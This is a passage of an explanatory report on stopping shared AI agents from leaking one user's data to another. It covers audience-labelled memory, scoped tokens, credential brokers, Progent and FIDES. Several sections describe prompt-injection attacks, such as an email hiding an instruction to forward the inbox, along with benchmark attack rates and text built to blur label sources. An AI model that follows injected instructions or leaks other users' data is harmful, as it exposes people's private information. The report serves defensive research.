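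Third, every route by which a memory can enter the context must apply the check. An agent may find memories by searching, looking up a name, following links in a graph or rereading recent messages. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a system in which exactly one route, lookup by record number, had lacked the check. Liu audited an existing agent and found that one kind of graph summary combined facts from several audiences without recording their sources. The system now shows those summaries only to the owner, and its direct lookup replies "not found" for both forbidden and missing items.

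Liu tested whether the checks worked by introducing faults into the software, such as reversing the rule or skipping one viewer. The test suite caught all 71 altered versions. This is good evidence against ordinary programming mistakes, but a new route into the context would need its own test.

### The test on 10,000 histories

In Liu's first experiment, which used 79 invented scenarios, the software added every permitted fact to the context and no forbidden ones. The unrestricted version used for comparison included the forbidden facts by design, so the experiment showed that the software followed the rule but not how much difference the rule would make in practice.

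The later test was far larger. A program generated 10,000 conversation histories with several participants, on themes such as family travel and client projects. Liu fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before looking at the results. The rule ran in two separately built memory stores, one a plain database and the other a graph of relationships. For each question the software selected five items for the context:

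| Method | Contexts with a forbidden item | Permitted evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted search | 82,266 of 100,000 | 67.4% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0 of 60,000 | 74.0% |
| Rank 20 items, then filter | 0 of 60,000 | 97.2% |
| Audience rule, plain database | 0 of 100,000 | 97.2% |
| Audience rule, graph | 0 of 100,000 | 97.2% |

The rule kept forbidden items out of all 200,000 contexts. The design ensures this if the software has no faults, so the recall figures are more informative. The agent found considerably more useful information under the rule than with unrestricted search, even though excluding so much could have made it miss some.

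This is because other people's notes had been taking up places in the search results. On one type of question, unrestricted search found 97.4% of the permitted evidence when there were no similar facts about other participants, and 61.6% when there were eight. The audience rule stayed at 97.4% because it kept those facts out of the ranking.

The size of this benefit in practice is unknown, because the program deliberately created the competing facts. Liu also tested the methods on 2,549 questions from three existing memory benchmarks, which have no competing facts from other audiences, and every method found the same amount of evidence.

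Filtering before ranking found exactly the same evidence as filtering after it in every history, so the results also don't show that filtering first is better. With at most eight competing facts and 20 places, filtering after ranking always left enough permitted items. A busy assistant could easily hold more than 20 relevant notes from other people's conversations, but the test didn't include that case.

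Liu expected the rule to reduce wrong-person substitutions, in which the agent answers a question about one participant with another's information, but the planned test did not support this. The agent made none in 9,965 answers with the plain database and none in 9,966 with the graph, against 7 in 9,984 with unrestricted search, a difference of about 0.07 percentage points. The test subtracted a safety margin of at least 0.17 points from the difference, so it could not have found an effect with so few errors.

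All seven differences favoured the rule. If the rule made no difference, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. Liu treats this calculation as exploratory because it wasn't in the original plan. The study's overall claim required every hypothesis to hold, and Liu reports that the study did not establish it.

The low number of substitutions is weak evidence about whether an agent would reveal the engineer's salary to the contractor. The test's questions had definite answers about a named person, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote the answers, almost always picked the right person's information. Revealing the engineer's salary to the contractor would not count as a substitution, because the salary is the right person's information.

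Liu also added the rule to an existing agent with a more complicated memory. The agent answered each of 42 scenarios five times, and an AI reviewer marked 195 of the 210 answers correct. In the other 15, the agent wrongly declined to answer. These came from three scenarios, involving a grant, an intersected audience and overlapping audiences, so the design seems to lose useful information when its harder features are used.

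Speed may be another problem. A successful search took 0.58 to 0.82 seconds in a store of only 134 items, though Liu measured this on a laptop that was also doing other work. Nobody has reported timings from a company's system.

Both papers have a single author, an independent researcher. AI tools wrote much of the code for the second paper and drafted its proofs, and AI judges graded the answers. A planned consistency check on those grades had not taken place when the paper appeared. The count of zero forbidden items doesn't depend on the grades, since a program can compare each context with the list of permitted items. Liu has released the two stores, 365 tests and the program that generates the histories, so other researchers can check that result. However, the existing agent's code is not public.

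### Purposes, roles and later readers

Liu implements only the recipient part of contextual integrity. Suppose Alice tells the owner and Bob in a group chat that she is having medical treatment. Months later, the same three people discuss who should lead a project. All three were in the original audience, so the software may put the treatment into the agent's context, where it could influence its recommendation. Nobody learns anything new, but Alice didn't share the information for that purpose.

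Listing who may see a memory also doesn't determine how much detail they should get. In a family example from *AgentSocialBench* (2026), Carol is recovering from surgery, and her agent may tell the others only that she is "recovering from a procedure". Under Liu's rule, the software could store that phrase as a separate item, and the owner could grant the family access to it. Somebody would still have to write and approve that phrase, and one for every other fact that people share in softened form.

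The rule treats a person with two roles as one viewer. When the HR director organises the office move, it lets the assistant use her salary notes because she is entitled to see them. A company could register her as two participants, one for each role, so that the assistant didn't use notes from her HR work for the move. The company would then need a reliable way to tell which role she was in, and she would need a grant for anything she wanted to use in both. This wouldn't work if she owned the assistant, because the owner belongs to every audience.

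The rule also counts only the people in the conversation as viewers. If the director privately asks for an update to send to the removal contractors, she is the only viewer, so the engineer's salary may enter the context even though the contractors will read the result. The same happens when an agent posts to a shared spreadsheet or sends an email during a private chat. To cover these cases, the software would have to identify where the text was going before selecting any memories, and count everyone who could read it there as a viewer.

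Files that an agent opens during the conversation also need a separate check. The finance chief's agent might have no memory of the salary schedules but open them when the analyst asks, so Liu's rule would have no memory to exclude. If the software saved the figures from that conversation, it would label them with everyone in the channel, because they were all present.

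## How can an agent's access be limited to the current user and task?

Audience rules control which memories reach the model, but the assistant can also open files, look up records and send messages during a conversation. How much it can access depends on whose permissions it uses.

With a shared service account, the office assistant can read payroll even while it works for the contractor.

With delegated access, the assistant uses the permissions of whoever is asking. The contractor can't open payroll, so the assistant can't open it for him either. Delegation would also have stopped John, the new hire with narrow permissions, from getting customer records through the marketing agent.

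Full delegation still gives an agent far more access than most tasks need. When the HR director asks for an update to send to the removal contractors, the assistant can read every salary in the company, and perhaps change them, because she can. One misunderstood instruction could affect any of this data, and the most data is at risk when the agent acts for the most senior users.

A narrower arrangement allows only what three separate limits have in common:

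access = U ∩ G ∩ T

U is what the requester may do, G is what the company lets the agent do for anyone, and T is what the present task needs. The contractor's estimate might work out like this:

| Permission | Contractor (U) | Assistant (G) | Estimate (T) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read project plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read contractor rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post to the shared workspace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
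| Read payroll | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read his invoices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Submit his timesheets | Yes | No | No | No |

The estimate has to include the cost of the engineer's time, so the task arguably needs payroll, but the contractor has no right to read it. The assistant must use an approved day rate instead, or tell him that a figure is missing. The three remaining permissions give it only the two read-to-send paths that the estimate needs, instead of the 21 it has with the service account.

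*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for a security layer around agents, applies the same intersection rule to limits set by the developer, the operator and the context. This prevents one careless grant from overriding the other limits, but a single missing permission can stop legitimate work.

The intersection doesn't limit what the assistant can repeat from Monday's note, so the company still needs a check on memory.

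T is the hardest of the three to determine because it depends on how the agent does the task. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares preparing a report from approved records on the agent's own computer with sending a larger dataset to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the report doesn't require it. Similarly, payroll looks necessary for the estimate only if the assistant plans to start from salaries. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent look for a good enough plan within its existing permissions before it asks for more.

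### Tasks that run when nobody is there

Suppose the contractor asks the assistant to update his estimate every Friday night. Delegated access usually starts when a user logs in, but nobody logs in to start this scheduled job. A developer could store a long-lived credential for him, but it might keep working after he leaves the project. Running the job on the service account would give the assistant access to payroll again.

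A safer design would store who requested the job, what it may read, where it may post and when it ends. Each Friday, the software would compare these terms with the contractor's current permissions and issue new access for that run only. If he had left the project, the job would stop. If the job needed an extra permission, it would have to wait for someone to approve the change.

Some background jobs, such as a monthly payroll report, belong to the company rather than any user. The agent needs its own identity with a narrow role for these jobs. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and changing data, and further approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data.

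Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed actions can outlive the approvals they relied on. How much revoking an approval can still prevent depends on how far the action has gone. The software can cancel a message in its own queue, but once it has submitted a request to another service, it needs that service's cooperation to cancel it. Nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. If a request times out, revoking the permission prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded, so the software needs to keep a record of the request and the permission that authorised it.

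### Short-lived tokens

A token is signed data that specifies what its holder may do in a service. When the contractor's request arrives, an authorisation service could check his login, work out the intersection and issue a token that names him, the assistant, the permitted actions and a ten-minute expiry. The workspace would check these details before accepting a post. Microsoft advises that every service make such checks on every call instead of trusting the software that coordinates the agent.

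Unlike a standing permission, this token expires after ten minutes, long before the next access review. But an agent can read a payroll file and save notes about it in that time, so the token also needs a narrow scope.

The scope can also widen by accident when software turns a user's decision into a token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token that permits sending any mail. If the agent addresses the message to Bob, the mail service accepts the token as valid. To prevent this, the token must include the recipient and the content, or other software must check both before the request reaches the mail service.

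When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, it should give that agent less access than it has itself. Some tokens, such as Macaroons, let a holder add restrictions but never remove them. In AgentKernel, a sub-agent's permissions must fall within those of the agent that created it, and revoking the creating agent's identity also revokes the sub-agent's.

Even correctly limited tokens can together permit more than the user authorised. If a user authorises one purchase and the agent passes the job to two buying agents, each with permission to buy one item, they may buy two items. The agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

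### Brokers that keep credentials from the model

An access token in the model's context is a secret that the agent could remember or repeat. A credential broker keeps the token out of the context by using it on the agent's behalf.

The HR director would connect her payroll account through a separate login page, without typing her password into the conversation. When the assistant needs the engineer's past pay rises, the model writes a request for them. The broker checks that the request fits the director's permissions and the current task, adds her credential, calls payroll and returns the answer. The model never receives the password, so the memory software can't copy it from the conversation.

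Zhou and Zhang describe two such systems. MiniScope forwards requests during a session without giving the agent reusable credentials, and cancels its session tokens if the user withdraws the authorisation behind them. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the approved description.

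A broker that checked only that a request came from the office assistant would be another confused deputy, because it would use the director's payroll credential for the contractor on Wednesday. The broker has to select the credential based on the authenticated user's identity, which is more reliable than labelling passwords with their owners and relying on the model to respect the labels. The agent must also have no way around the broker, such as a password left in a configuration file.

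The broker protects only the password. The engineer's pay history still enters the context, and the memory software can save it.

### Letting a model write the rules for each task

No administrator can write a separate policy for every request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow messages only to a particular person. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

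The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before it has read any outside material. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email with a to-do list. The policy then changes as follows:

| Stage | What the agent may do, or would like to do | Change | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Search for that email | First policy | At once |
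| To-do list found | Read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name, post a summary to Slack | Wider | After approval |
| Slack name found | Post to Slack only under that name | Narrower | At once |
| Emails read, one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox | Send email to a stranger | Wider | After approval |

After a tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the tool's result. If it might, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy. A solver, which is a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds in every case, then compares the calls allowed by the new policy, A(P′), with those allowed by the old one, A(P). The update takes effect automatically only if

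A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A hidden instruction can therefore trick the model into requesting more access, but the model can't grant it. The company can send each request to a person, set different rules for different tools, or automatically accept or reject all requests. Rejecting them all would suit the Friday-night job. The company can also set fixed rules for every task, which users can't override by approving a request.

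Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The researchers approved every request for wider access in these tests, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates lowered the rate to 2.5%, and human review lowered it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

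These are good results against injected instructions, but they have little bearing on the contractor's case. Progent treats the user's request as trustworthy and works out what it requires. If the request is for an estimate of labour costs, the model could reasonably allow a payroll lookup. Progent can limit access to what the task needs, but the company must also limit it to what the user is allowed to access, for example through fixed rules for each requester.

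Progent also checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from stating a remembered salary in its reply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this limitation and warns that malicious text in a tool's result could cause a policy update that loosens the restrictions. Progent's current version requires approval for any loosening, so preventing this now depends on whoever approves the change.

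### How well do people decide, and can software predict it?

Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools to complete a request, in areas such as travel, health and finance. They could allow or refuse sharing, and either apply that choice always or be asked again next time. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that this could happen.

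Most people shared too much. They shared unnecessary data in 78% of cases when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and in 38% even when they recognized that it wasn't. Nobody made the appropriate choice for every item, and fewer than one in five did so for at least 90% of items. People were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task required them.

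The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from earlier answers by that person and similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% when it had no history for the person. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the cases it was confident about, but users would have to make the remaining decisions themselves.

An accuracy of 85.1% is low for an agent that makes several such decisions per task. If a task involves five independent decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.851⁵, or about 55%. At 94.4% accuracy, it is still 25%. Overall accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, although some do more harm than others. Wrongly withholding a date of birth may delay a booking, while the user can't take back a passport number that the agent has wrongly shared.

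Even a perfect prediction might not be a good decision. Wu and colleagues trained the model to predict what people would choose, so it would learn to overshare for someone who usually overshares. The participants were also deciding about their own data. The contractor has no right to approve the use of the engineer's salary, even if software correctly predicts that he would click "yes".

### Labels that travel with the data

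Information-flow control addresses the unneeded paths that separate permissions leave open, such as the one from payroll to the workspace. Like ADEPT, it labels data and carries the label over to anything made from that data.

The standard theory comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Dorothy Denning, 1976). A lattice orders labels so that any two have a least upper bound, called their join. For secrecy, the join is the least restrictive label that respects both originals. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to agents. If each label lists the people who may read something, the join is the intersection of the lists, as in Liu's treatment of summaries. Only the director and the manager could then read an estimate made from the salary and the project plan, even though the contractor may read the plan.

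If S is the set of people who may read a piece of data, and R is the set who can read the channel where the agent wants to send it, the software allows the call only if

R ⊆ S

The software blocks the post because the contractor can read the workspace. It would also block the labour cost of 18,000 euros, because a figure's label depends on the information used to produce it. A filter that looks for "72,000" would miss that figure. Since the software checks the destination, the rule also covers text that the director requests in private and then sends to the removal contractors.

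Labels don't catch everything an observer might infer. If the agent sends a standard budget warning only when a salary exceeds 70,000 euros, anyone who sees the warning can infer that the salary is above that amount, even if the warning's text is public. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly every call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read a secret.

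### How one secret restricts a whole session

Software can't easily tell which parts of the context influenced a model's answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so a basic system keeps one label for the session and joins it with the label of everything the model reads:

| The assistant reads | Who may read the item | Who may read later output |
|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Director, manager, contractor | Director, manager, contractor |
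| Engineer's salary | Director, manager | Director, manager |
| Office opening hours | Everyone | Director, manager |
| Director's private note | Director | Director |

The last column can only shrink. Once the assistant has read the salary, it can't send the contractor the opening hours, even though anyone is allowed to know them. Restrictions accumulate much as permissions do in privilege creep, and in a long session the assistant may soon be unable to send anything to anyone. A company whose assistant was blocked early in the day might well switch the labels off.

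Zou and colleagues' AgentKernel labels each memory separately. In their example, a session contains a user's preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and a passage from the web (untrusted and public). A single label for the whole session would make everything untrusted and secret. AgentKernel divides the conversation into segments with known origins and identifies which segments support each memory. It then looks for the least restrictive label that fits, so the preference can stay trusted and public.

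Separate labels are safe only if the system identifies the sources correctly. If it attributes an estimate only to the project plan when the salary also influenced the estimate, the label will be too permissive. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that text designed to blur the boundaries between sources could cause this mistake, which a session-wide label would prevent. Their second defence is to limit the agent's tools, but this wouldn't help if the workspace were a permitted destination. The paper presents a design and a security argument but no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen.

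FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, also uses a session label but lets the model work without reading the secret. It can store a restricted tool result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The assistant could write the pay letter by telling the letter tool to insert that variable, which would leave the session's label unchanged. The software would check the salary's label when sending the letter.

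Sometimes the agent needs to know something about the hidden data before it can choose its next step. FIDES can pass the variable to a second model, which has no tools, and restrict the answer to a fixed format such as yes or no. A policy may then treat the answer more leniently than free text because it carries so little information. But repeated questions can reveal much more, and seventeen yes-or-no answers are enough to find a salary to the nearest euro among 131,072 (2¹⁷) possibilities. Zhou and Zhang point out that even one bit can matter a great deal if the question is whether a confidential draft has been approved for release.

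Giving each task a fresh context, as with a change of role, would also keep the salary out of the estimate. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, APPA, that uses isolated branches so that an agent can keep working when a restriction blocks its current path. Using fresh contexts is simpler than tracking every influence on an answer, but it does little good if the contexts draw on the same unfiltered memory.

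None of these methods can give the contractor an estimate that depends on the salary. For that, someone with authority has to approve a release, which is called declassification. The director might approve a day rate for the engineer, for use only in this contractor's estimate. The approved rate would get its own label, while the salary and everything else derived from it would stay restricted. If she approved "payroll information for estimates" instead, that single approval could expose the whole team's pay.

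### What the checks cost, and what the tests leave out

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 malicious ones. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed without an attack and the number of injections that succeeded in separate tests with attacks. The counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
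|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The checks stopped every injection whether or not the agent could hide data in variables, so the variables mainly helped recover some of the lost usefulness. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. Costa and colleagues call the overall loss modest, but that is hard to accept for GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that used the variables better, FIDES completed 68% of tasks in the travel setting, up from 41%. Current models might do better still.

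A cautious system should refuse some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Under the policy, text from an untrusted file can't trigger a payment, so the software blocked these payments even when the file was harmless.

The test measured protection against injected instructions, which is a different problem from the office assistant's. The experiment hid data in variables only when the data was untrusted, so secret but trusted data, such as the engineer's salary, would have stayed in view. FIDES also labels what users type as public by default, so the salary that the director typed on Monday would carry no restriction unless the company had changed that setting.

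The software also checked tool calls but not replies, because Costa and colleagues assumed that answering the user was harmless. That makes sense for an agent that serves one person, but with a shared assistant, the contractor would learn the salary from the reply. Their framework does allow a check before each reply, so a company could check whether the requester is allowed to receive the information, as it would for any other recipient.

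Blocking every injection in the Progent or FIDES tests therefore doesn't show that an agent prevents leaks between users. To measure those leaks, researchers would have to have one user give the agent a secret, have a second user give it an ordinary task, and count how often the secret reached the second user's context, reply or tool calls. They would also have to count how many of the second user's tasks the agent completed, since an agent could avoid leaks by sending nothing.
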